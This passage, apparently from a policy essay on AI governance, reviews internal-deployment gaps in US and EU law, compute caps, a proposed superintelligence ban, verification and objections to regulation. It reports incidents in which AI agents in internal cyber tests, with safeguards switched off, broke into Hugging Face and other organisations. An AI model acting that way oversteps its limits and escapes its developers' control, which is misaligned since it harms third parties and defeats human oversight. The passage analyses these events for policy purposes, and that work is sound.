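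The post uses Mythos as an example. Anthropic began using the first version internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it publicly four months later. Supporters of testing count that restraint as a success. The post tentatively calls it a mistake, arguing that Mythos posed no significant risk of global catastrophe and that the delay kept outsiders from understanding what frontier AI could do and from using it for defence and safety research.

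The author is far from confident and gives good reasons for doubt. Holding back a model probably reduces misuse in the short term. Public release also lets other developers use the model for their own AI research or train on its outputs, which could bring dangerous systems sooner. The post calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release.

The argument is strong against a testing law that delays release but leaves internal use alone. A law that delayed both would not widen the gap, and the post recommends delaying release only in that case. Publishing test results when internal use begins would also help, since people would at least learn what the model can do. By the post's reasoning, this would be a poor substitute for access, but it wouldn't give attackers the model.

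### What four laws say about internal use

American state laws have moved some way towards METR's position. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found that all four share three weaknesses: their scope is unclear, their assessments do not keep up with changing systems, and officials cannot ask about a model unless they already know about it.

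The analysis describes the texts as of January 2026. New York's amendment did not become law until March, but the New York provisions it describes are almost identical to California's, which fits the amended act.

| | When internal use counts | What prompts a new assessment or report | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, S.B. 53 | When a large developer uses a model "extensively", which the law does not define | The company's own criteria, plus a summary every quarter | Confidential summaries of risk assessments |
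| New York, RAISE Act | The same wording, for models with a link to New York | The same | Confidential summaries and a register of developers |
| EU AI Act and Code | Disputed | A change that undermines the earlier safety case, in the company's judgment | A general framework, incident reports, and more on request |
| Proposed federal act | Developers must take part, but the ban for non-compliance concerns release | Yearly updates of a plan sent to Congress | Code, data and weights on request |

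California and New York both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that keeps a model to itself does not have to publish a release report. But both states regulate internal use separately. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review its assessments before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". It must also say in an incident report whether internal use was involved, and send officials a confidential summary of its assessments of risks from internal use every quarter.

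Kwon and Casper object that nobody knows what "extensively" means. It could refer to how long a company uses a model, how many people use it, or how much the company relies on the results. A week's trial by a dozen researchers would presumably fall below any sensible threshold, and using a model to write most of the company's code would exceed it. A company can choose its own interpretation for the cases in between, at least until a court or regulator disagrees.

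The federal proposal would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a government evaluation programme whether or not they release anything, and the Department of Energy could demand their code, training data and model weights. But the main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and the proposal defines deployment as giving access to the model outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that this sanction would not constrain a company that never releases its model.

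Even where a law covers internal use, a model can change faster than it is assessed. An internal model has no customers who need a stable version, so the company can train it further every day, give it new tools, or connect it to other models. S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act let the company decide which changes are large enough to disclose. Suppose a company disregards any change that improves performance by less than 5% and makes one 3% improvement a week. After 13 weeks, performance will have risen by about 47%, though no single change was large enough to disclose. The quarterly summary due then would contain the company's account of the risks but not the test data.

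The EU's Code of Practice ties reassessment to events such as a new tool or more computation at run time, which is probably better than a fixed calendar. Signatories must reassess when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has "materially undermined" their earlier case for the model's safety, so the company decides when that threshold is met. Internal deployment may also have no clear start, because researchers can begin by experimenting with a model and gradually come to depend on it.

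The remaining weakness is that officials cannot learn much about an internal model unless the company tells them. Once a model is released, customers, journalists and rival companies can examine it, and they reveal things its developer did not mention. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need details such as training compute and use to establish that the law applies, but cannot compel a company to provide those details until they have established this. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies submit protocols before testing begins.

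New York requires large developers to register with an office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the filing every two years. The office will therefore know which companies to ask, but not which models they have. In Europe, developers must submit detailed model reports only when they place a model on the market. For a model kept inside the company, officials mainly get the company's general framework and reports of serious incidents.

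Kwon and Casper may overstate how hard it is to know whom to ask. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, and officials can name most of them. A regulator with the legal power could ask each one to list every model trained with more than a given amount of compute, released or not. The regulator would find it much harder to judge from a summary whether a company has described a model's abilities correctly. The yearly audits in the Illinois law could help if they covered claims about internal use.

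They also suggest basing legal duties on how a system is used, such as whether it performs work the company relies on or has access to sensitive infrastructure. That would capture the risk well, but officials would depend on the company to report this use. A threshold based on the computation used to run a model would be easier to check, but it might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

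The quarterly summaries are the most useful of these provisions for warning of AGI, because officials could learn from them about an internal model months before anyone outside the company used it. But the summaries cover only catastrophic risks, so a company with a model that matched its staff at most of their work could report only the model's effect on the risk of cyberattacks.

### Whether the EU Act covers a model that nobody sells

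The AI Act does not explicitly state whether it applies to a model that its developer never releases. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls this an open question and argues that the Act usually does apply. Pistillo (2025) gives the detailed reasoning and tests the arguments on both sides in a memorandum, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. Kwon and Casper reach a similar view but rely on Pistillo for much of it, so they add little independent support.

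The dispute begins with the difference between a model and a system, which is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do useful work. The Act applies to anyone who puts an AI *system* into service in the EU, and it defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the provider's "own use". For a general-purpose *model*, the same article refers only to placing it on the market. A company could therefore argue that the duties on models do not apply to a model it has never sold.

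Apollo's answer comes from Recital 97, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles. It says that a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service. Companies usually need to connect a model to tools and data before it can do much for them, so most serious internal use would qualify. This reading is plausible, but recitals only help courts interpret a law and don't create duties themselves. Other parts of Recital 97 could support either side. It says that the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that have no consequences for third parties or people's rights, but that models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties.

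The Act also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Apollo reads this exemption as ending when internal deployment begins. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Apollo thinks this exemption is narrow, because another recital distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. On that reading, a model built to study how neural networks work would be exempt, but one that helps engineers develop the next commercial model would not. But the Act does not define scientific research, and Apollo accepts that the Commission could define it broadly enough to include very large projects.

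Apollo's arguments also rely on a connection with the EU, such as use of the system there, staff based there, or people there using its outputs. An American company might avoid all of these by keeping a model and its outputs away from its European offices, although this would be awkward if the model helps to write products sold in Europe.

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Andrš (2026) agrees that the Act may still cover models that companies never release, and warns companies not to assume otherwise. She considers the question especially important for recursive self-improvement, because it would often happen inside a company.

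Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. This would let officials investigate an escaped model but would not warn them of the escape, because the power Regnier describes applies only after the escape has happened.

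### The Hugging Face incident

The July attack on Hugging Face is a good test of these laws because it happened before release and affected another company. OpenAI was testing its models' cyber abilities internally and had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous actions, to measure the models' full ability.

At least two models took part in the incident. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reported on 23 July that OpenAI had initially named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced "pre-release" model. OpenAI's technical report in August, which Andrš quotes, attributed the "broadest confirmed role" to an "internal-only research model". The two descriptions have different legal consequences. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large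 pre-training run, the main stage of training, and that the Act's duties apply throughout the lifecycle. If OpenAI was preparing a model for sale, this makes it easier to argue that the duties applied during testing. If the model was only for internal research, whether they applied depends on how the dispute over own use and research is resolved.

The word "research" does not settle that dispute. If the model was already helping to develop OpenAI's products and there was a connection with the EU, the Act would probably cover it under Apollo's reading. If OpenAI had only tested it, the exemption for testing before deployment might apply. Officials would need to know what else the model had been doing inside the company, which is the kind of information Kwon and Casper say they lack.

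The attack began on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI told the public the next day. Commission officials said at a briefing on 31 July that OpenAI had informed them before its announcement, and that Anthropic had also told them in advance about break-ins at three other organisations during its own tests, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If these accounts are accurate, the Commission learned of OpenAI's role about a day before the public did, and roughly eleven days after the attack began.

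A shorter deadline for incident reports would hardly have helped. OpenAI could not report its agents' role before discovering it, and by then the victim had announced the attack. Earlier notice would have required better monitoring inside OpenAI, or a duty to tell officials about the model or the test beforehand.

S.B. 53's quarterly summaries might have done some of this. If OpenAI was using the research model extensively, it should have assessed the risks of internal use, including loss of human control, and summarised them for the state. But a company might argue that an evaluation does not count as use, and the law does not require companies to announce individual tests. The RAISE Act was not yet in force.

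The AI Act also requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold for systemic risk, as the law firm WilmerHale (2025) explains. If the Act covered the research model and its training compute exceeded the threshold, the AI Office could have learned of the model before the test began. It would not have learned from the notice that OpenAI planned to run the model without safeguards, or how well the test environment would contain it. Of the existing duties, this one was probably the most likely to alert officials to the model itself.

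If the proposed federal act had already been law, the Department of Energy could have requested the model, but only if someone at the department had known it existed.

The incident supports METR's claim that harm can occur before release. But METR also wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, and the attack happened during such a test. Earlier testing is safer only if the company can contain a model with its safeguards off. The incident supports Apollo's argument about internal deployment less directly, because OpenAI was measuring the models' abilities rather than using them for its ordinary work.

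In September, Google disclosed a problem similar to OpenAI's: a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). This makes it harder to treat the Hugging Face attack as one company's mistake.

EU officials had limited powers when the attack occurred. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but that the Commission could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026. By October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for detailed information about their security, outside evaluations and model monitoring. Hardwareluxx, drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), says the Commission considered the companies'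 voluntary accounts insufficient. The Commission had not found any breach of the Act. The AI Office has about 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few for the risks it has to handle.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the OpenAI attack was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. In September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a later security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but does not make entirely clear how serious an incident has to be.

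## The case that only limits on development could prevent AGI

Even if stricter reporting rules made companies disclose much more about their internal work, officials would mostly learn about models that already exist. People who want to prevent AGI altogether think that is too late, because by then the company is under heavy pressure to use what it has paid for. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, writes, "Developing systems and then deciding whether they are deeply unsafe is a dangerous road." He wants governments to decide in advance what companies may train.

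Limits on development would avoid the kind of dispute that followed Astra's release, because nobody would have to agree on whether a system is AGI. Officials would need a quantity they can measure before training starts and the legal power to refuse permission to train.

Officials might also prevent AGI by halting a training run at a checkpoint, so the claim that *only* limits on development could work is too strong. But unlike a fixed limit on training, this approach would require tests at one checkpoint to reliably predict what the model could do at the next, and officials would have to decide quickly while very expensive chips sat idle.

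### Aguirre's caps on computation

Aguirre notes that developers know only one way to make powerful general AI, which is to run enormous computations through neural networks. Anyone can copy software for almost nothing and send it across a border, but the specialised chips used for these computations are expensive and extremely hard to make. He therefore proposes controlling what the chips may do.

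Governments would cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10^27 operations and the speed at which a model runs at 10^20 operations per second. Developers would also have to report the computation used for any model above 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 per second. At first they would send good-faith estimates every quarter, and later the hardware would produce cryptographic proof of the figures.

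Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, about as many as OpenAI used for Astra, and each performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The company would pass the reporting threshold in a little over two days and reach the cap on total computation in about 230 days. The newest chips are faster, so the largest developers may already be close to the cap.

Enforcement would rely on security features similar to those that stop a phone from running an unapproved operating system. A chip could carry a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also stop after a licensed number of operations until it received permission for more, or shut down if someone moved it to another country. Training could also generate proof of the code, data and amount of computation a developer used.

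Aguirre says that the relevant chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version of this scheme, and that a handful of large companies could verify compliance because the supply chain is concentrated. That is probably right for future chips, but companies already own many chips and would have little reason to install an update that restricts them.

The caps are mainly meant to stop superintelligence. Aguirre doubts they would stop AGI, because computation is only a proxy for ability, which is only a proxy for risk. He thinks a cap would have to be "quite low" to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society.

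A rough calculation supports him. A model performs about two operations per active parameter (an adjustable number it uses at each step) for every word fragment it produces. Under the speed cap, a model with a trillion active parameters could produce 50 million fragments per second, enough to run half a million copies at 100 fragments per second each. If one copy could do a skilled person's job, the cap would permit a very large workforce.

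For AGI itself, Aguirre relies on liability and licensing. Under his proposal, a company that develops a highly capable, general system able to act on its own would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if the company had taken reasonable care. Its executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A company could avoid this strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Judges could also order a company to stop a dangerous training run.

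Liability is meant to make companies decide not to build AGI until they can control it. But no company could pay for a global catastrophe, so the threat of damages is weakest where the potential harm is greatest. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for such risks in the long run, and he wants a regulator to take over and issue licences in several tiers. Developers of the most capable systems would have to provide quantitative guarantees of safety and control before development began. That rule could prevent AGI, but officials would have to rely on forecasts because the system would not exist yet.

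### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar chose a much lower threshold for their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which they introduced on 23 September 2026. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The EU uses the same threshold to impose extra duties rather than a halt.

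The sponsors changed the ban's definition of superintelligence in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from the bill's announcement on 3 September, defined it as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. This would have covered AGI as most people use the term. The version they introduced covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, according to their press release, published by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system that only matched people would fall outside this part of the definition, but one that outperformed them at most work, as OpenAI's charter describes AGI, probably would not. Neither document specifies whether "human" means an average person or an expert, and the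 difference could amount to years of progress.

Under both versions, a system would also count as superintelligence if it had the ability to disempower humanity, whatever else it could do.

The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore shorten it by rushing the rules or prolong it by leaving posts empty. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model publicly. The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and oversee the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

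Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as dissolving the company, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business.

Nobody has an exact count of the models trained with more than 10^25 operations, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Meta did for Llama 3.1, which it trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations and released for download in 2024. Most flagship models since then have probably used more. If about ten companies worldwide have each trained between three and ten such models since 2023, the total is between 30 and 100, depending partly on whether updates count as new models. The pause would apply to work on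 such models in the United States, which is essentially all frontier work there, but it would not recall copies of Llama that people have already downloaded.

Some people who build these systems support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Sanders's office argued that AI companies had promised to pause if their technology became unsafe but had taken no meaningful steps toward pausing. That criticism was somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in August.

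The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and its sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a priority if they won both chambers in November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In an interview released on 11 November, after the elections, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and thought it might attract Republicans, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

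### Banning an outcome or its precursors

A law that bans "AI that could destroy humanity" is difficult to enforce. If the proof that a system belongs in that category is the destruction itself, it comes too late for anyone to enforce the law. A ban on AGI defined by its effects on the economy has a milder form of this problem, because regulators could confirm a violation only after those effects had occurred. To prevent something, a law has to specify earlier steps that an inspector can check.

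Arms control treaties have usually defined what they limit by measurable properties rather than by the harm it could cause. The treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors could visit the sites and count them.

A precise list of banned items can still leave out equally dangerous ones. The 1994 federal assault weapons ban named particular guns and features, so people could tell what was illegal, but many equally powerful hunting rifles stayed on sale because they lacked those features. An AI law could likewise ban a few measurable traits that have little to do with the danger.

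The Sanders–Casar bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, deceiving humans, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and self-modification. The ban covers internal use, so a company could not avoid it by choosing not to release a model.

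| Part of the bill | What officials would have to establish | When they could first establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | The system exceeds people across most domains, or could disempower humanity | After somebody has built it |
| Ban on precursors | The system has one of six listed traits | At the first checkpoint where tests reveal the trait |
| Pause on advanced AI | Training uses 10^25 operations or more | Before training, from the company's plans |

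Only the pause could reliably stop a system before anyone built it. After the pause, the department would have to rely on companies' plans and on tests for the listed traits. Several of those traits are matters of degree. For example, nearly every coding assistant speeds up AI research to some extent, and a chatbot that wins a bluffing game has deceived a human. The bill would therefore need good tests and agreed thresholds, and the lack of these also makes AGI hard to detect under a testing rule.

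Reason objects that the precursor ban would outlaw AI that companies already use. In their own press release, the sponsors claim that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", and both are listed traits. Reason also cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable. Reason thinks the word "automate" leaves less room for argument, but a court could decide that it means automating the whole process, which no company has done.

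This vagueness is more serious because the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. An engineer would have to guess whether a prosecutor might later conclude that a trait "could lead to" superintelligence, and might face prison for guessing wrong.

Supporters could reply that nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies, so the law should start with an overly broad ban and narrow it as scientists learn more. This is a reasonable way to treat an irreversible risk, but it means the bill would in practice ban much of current frontier AI, which is not clear from its title.

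Casar's smaller bill would have to solve the same drafting problem. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he has described recursive self-improvement as a central target of the Act, but Reason found that the term appears only once in the text, without a definition. A workable bill might instead ban something specific, such as letting AI agents start large training runs without a person's approval. Inspectors could check a company's records for violations, though researchers could satisfy the rule by approving every request without reading it.

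### Slowing development without a ban

Other people worried about AGI want the ability to slow development when necessary rather than a permanent ban. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for this in July 2026, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the same request in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

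A plan to slow down at some point gives testing a larger role than a ban does, because someone has to tell governments or companies when to slow down. Evaluators working inside a company could see results from checkpoints and internal use long before the public did. A slowdown could give researchers time to learn how to control more capable systems. It would delay AGI for as long as it lasted, and people who expect AGI to be beneficial once it is safe would consider that enough.

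An evaluator can recommend slowing down but cannot make a company do it. Companies also have trouble slowing down together, because each benefits from continuing while the others stop, and an agreement among competitors to restrict development could raise antitrust problems. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". A law could let a regulator order a slowdown, which would combine Amodei's aim with part of Sanders's method.

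Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their bill and asked for "a more measured approach". He has separately called for an enforceable, verifiable agreement between the United States and China.

### Other countries

The most common objection to an American limit is that China would continue developing AI. A ban in one country could stop companies from building AGI there, but a foreign developer might still build it under rules that Americans had no part in writing. President Trump describes AI as a race and told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

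Sanders replies that Reagan negotiated with Gorbachev despite regarding communism as an enemy, and that the United States and China could negotiate too. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements banning superintelligence and to use export controls to keep others from building it. The domestic pause would not depend on such an agreement, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to this.

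Aguirre agrees that developers can easily evade a local ban by moving elsewhere. In his plan, the United States and China would each decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence. They would then sign an agreement with strong verification so that each could be confident the other was not cheating. The plan depends on both governments believing that superintelligence would escape its owner's control. If either believes it would control the system and gain a decisive advantage, it has a reason to cheat.

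Politicians in the United States and Britain have proposed bills for a ban, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), but these are a long way from a treaty. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has asked for a more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". This might be a more realistic first step, because inspectors who were already counting chips for a safety agreement could later check a cap.

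### Hidden training

Even governments willing to enforce a cap would need to know whether anyone was secretly training a model above it, and this is much easier to check when the cap is high.

At the same chip speed as before, a developer would need 100,000 chips to reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations in 230 days. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Power companies, chip suppliers and people viewing satellite images would all have a chance of noticing. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take more than 60 years, but reaching 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, would take only 230 days. Those 1,000 chips would draw about 1.5 megawatts and could fit in part of an ordinary data centre.

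Aguirre thinks a cap on computation would have to be low to prevent AGI, which makes verification a serious difficulty. Inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters than under a higher cap, which would be easier to verify but might permit AGI. The problem would get worse as chips became faster and developers learned to do more with less computation.

If controls built into each chip made it report its location and connect only to approved neighbouring chips, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would be harder to assemble. Aguirre says that inspectors could receive measurements of computation without seeing a company's data or model, and that anyone could inspect the monitoring software. Rival governments would still have to trust the hardware. China might suspect that an American chip was spying on it, and American officials might suspect that Chinese engineers had altered a chip to underreport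 its computation.

A country could also verify a limit on construction, because outsiders can see a large building site without access to the company. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a House bill from June, would halt new data centres until Congress passes safeguards, according to LegiScan. However, companies could still train new models in existing centres, and the halt would also stop data centres that have nothing to do with AGI.

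Verification can therefore show fairly well how many chips a country has gathered in one place, and perhaps how much computation they have done. It is much worse at detecting what someone has learned to do with a few chips.

### Lost benefits

The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) called the Sanders–Casar bill "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. If a ban delayed a cure by ten years, people would die as a result. Both supporters and opponents of a ban have to weigh those deaths against the risk of a catastrophe.

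Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he also expects medical breakthroughs. Aguirre would use liability to steer companies towards tools that lack at least one of the three properties he fears in combination. A system that predicts protein folding brilliantly but can do nothing else would face much lighter rules, as would a capable general assistant that cannot act independently.

The disagreement is partly about whether these narrower tools could deliver most of the benefits, and nobody knows how much they could deliver. Specialised systems have already helped biologists a great deal, so a ban on AGI would not end medical progress from AI. But much research consists of reading widely, choosing what to try next and correcting mistakes, and a ban would restrict AI with these general abilities.

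How much useful work a limit would block also depends heavily on where it is set. Aguirre's starting cap would let companies use most current models and develop many new ones. The bill's threshold of 10^25 operations would stop work on nearly every successor to current models, including many that posed little danger, until the new department was ready to decide which could go ahead.

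## The case against binding rules on model development

Some critics of binding rules on AI development argue that harm depends on how people use a model, so the law should govern uses. Other objections are that fixed rules soon go out of date, that a country regulating alone would lose its lead, and that a power to approve models would favour large companies and invite political abuse. Few critics hold all of these views, and some who fear political abuse want Congress to pass binding rules of a different kind.

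### Regulating uses instead of models

The same language model can help a hospital write software and help a criminal attack the hospital's network. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who opposed S.B. 1047 in 2024, would regulate finished products rather than the models they use. He compared AI models to electric motors. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. In his veto message, Governor Newsom also objected that the bill set strict standards for large models without considering whether anyone would use them in high-risk settings.

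According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), supporters of regulating the uses of AI instead of its development want developers to be free to experiment without licences or "thickets of technical standards". Courts also have long experience with harmful uses. A prosecutor can prove that somebody broke into a network without deciding whether the software used was AGI.

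Without binding rules, developers could still be held responsible. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an investigation by Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies. A White House task force is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on old laws too.

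But laws about how models are used work best when a person has done something wrong with one. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during an internal test, and nobody has shown that an employee told them to. The main federal law against hacking generally requires someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, so prosecutors might struggle to find a defendant. Hugging Face could still sue, but only after the damage was done. The law would do even less about a company that used one model internally to build a more capable one, since every step could be legal.

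Laws about how AI is used would also give little warning of AGI. Programming, office work and research are lawful, so someone could use a model that did all of them as well as people do without breaking a law or having to report it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reject rules that target particular uses or particular models. They would instead regulate large AI developers as companies, which could cover a company's internal activities whether or not it releases anything. Someone can therefore oppose licensing models and still support binding duties on their developers.

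### Rules that go out of date

S.B. 53 took effect 15 months after Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047. The audits in the Illinois law will begin about 18 months after Governor Pritzker signed it. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every six months, models will by then be able to complete tasks about eight times as long as they could when he signed the law.

An outdated test can be worse than no test. Suppose a law required developers to test models on a fixed set of multiple-choice biology questions. Once every model scored close to 100%, the results would no longer show whether a new model was more dangerous than the last. Companies would still have to pay for the test, and officials might take compliance as a sign that the models were safe. The same could happen with a legal test for AGI, especially if developers trained their models to pass or fail it.

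A legislature can require testing and let an agency choose and update the tests. This answers much of the objection, but it gives the agency more discretion, which worries people who fear political abuse.

The case for waiting is stronger if AGI is far away. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. He opposed S.B. 1047, arguing that governments should regulate applications rather than basic technology. If he is right about language models, a limit designed for today's models would restrict systems that would never become AGI, and might not fit the systems that eventually did.

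Slow adoption of AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect, would also be a good reason to doubt the value of a permanent ban now. It would be a weaker objection to testing and reporting, because they want early warning of recursive self-improvement, and somebody would have to collect the evidence for it.

### The race with China

Trump said at the White House in September that the race for superintelligence would have "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Concern about losing that race can also persuade people who fear AGI to oppose binding rules, because American limits would make the world less safe if they let a less careful Chinese developer build AGI first.

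This worry affected even a voluntary testing policy. In May 2026, Trump postponed a ceremony for an executive order on AI because he thought a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday reported. He signed an order less than two weeks later. The final version asked companies for about a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

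Suppose American companies are six months ahead of their Chinese competitors. A 90-day delay before release would use up half that lead in the products people can buy, and a 30-day delay would use up a sixth. But if a company could keep using the model for research during the review, its lead in building the next model might hardly change. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against a cap or pause on training than against a test before release.

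Some binding rules, such as a duty to secure model weights, could even protect the leader's position in the AI race. A thief who copied the weights could erase months of advantage at once.

### Large companies and political abuse

Compliance costs fall more heavily on small companies. If testing costs $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of that revenue on it, while one with $50 million would spend 20%. A month's delay is also more dangerous for a start-up that is running out of money. Large companies can afford more lobbyists, and they may persuade officials to write rules that suit them, an outcome economists call regulatory capture. According to Baker Botts, Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that create an anti-competitive "moat".

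A law can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as California's does from its heaviest duties. But exemptions do little to prevent political abuse, because a president could still favour one large company over another.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, describes two ways this could happen. The administration might secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. It might also hold back one company's model while approving another from a company in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and Conner offers no evidence that either has happened. He has more evidence that the administration is hostile to Anthropic, which it has fought in court to designate a "supply chain risk".

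Conner wants Congress to pass a law that sets clear requirements for frontier models and lets the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. His argument counts against giving officials broad powers in secret, and it might even support a binding rule over informal pressure.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is the clearest attempt so far to test frontier models without binding rules on their development. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, after Mythos Preview's cyber abilities had alarmed officials.

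The order gives the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies must set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director consults other officials and then decides which models qualify.

A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The public might have to wait longer, because this release is limited to those partners.

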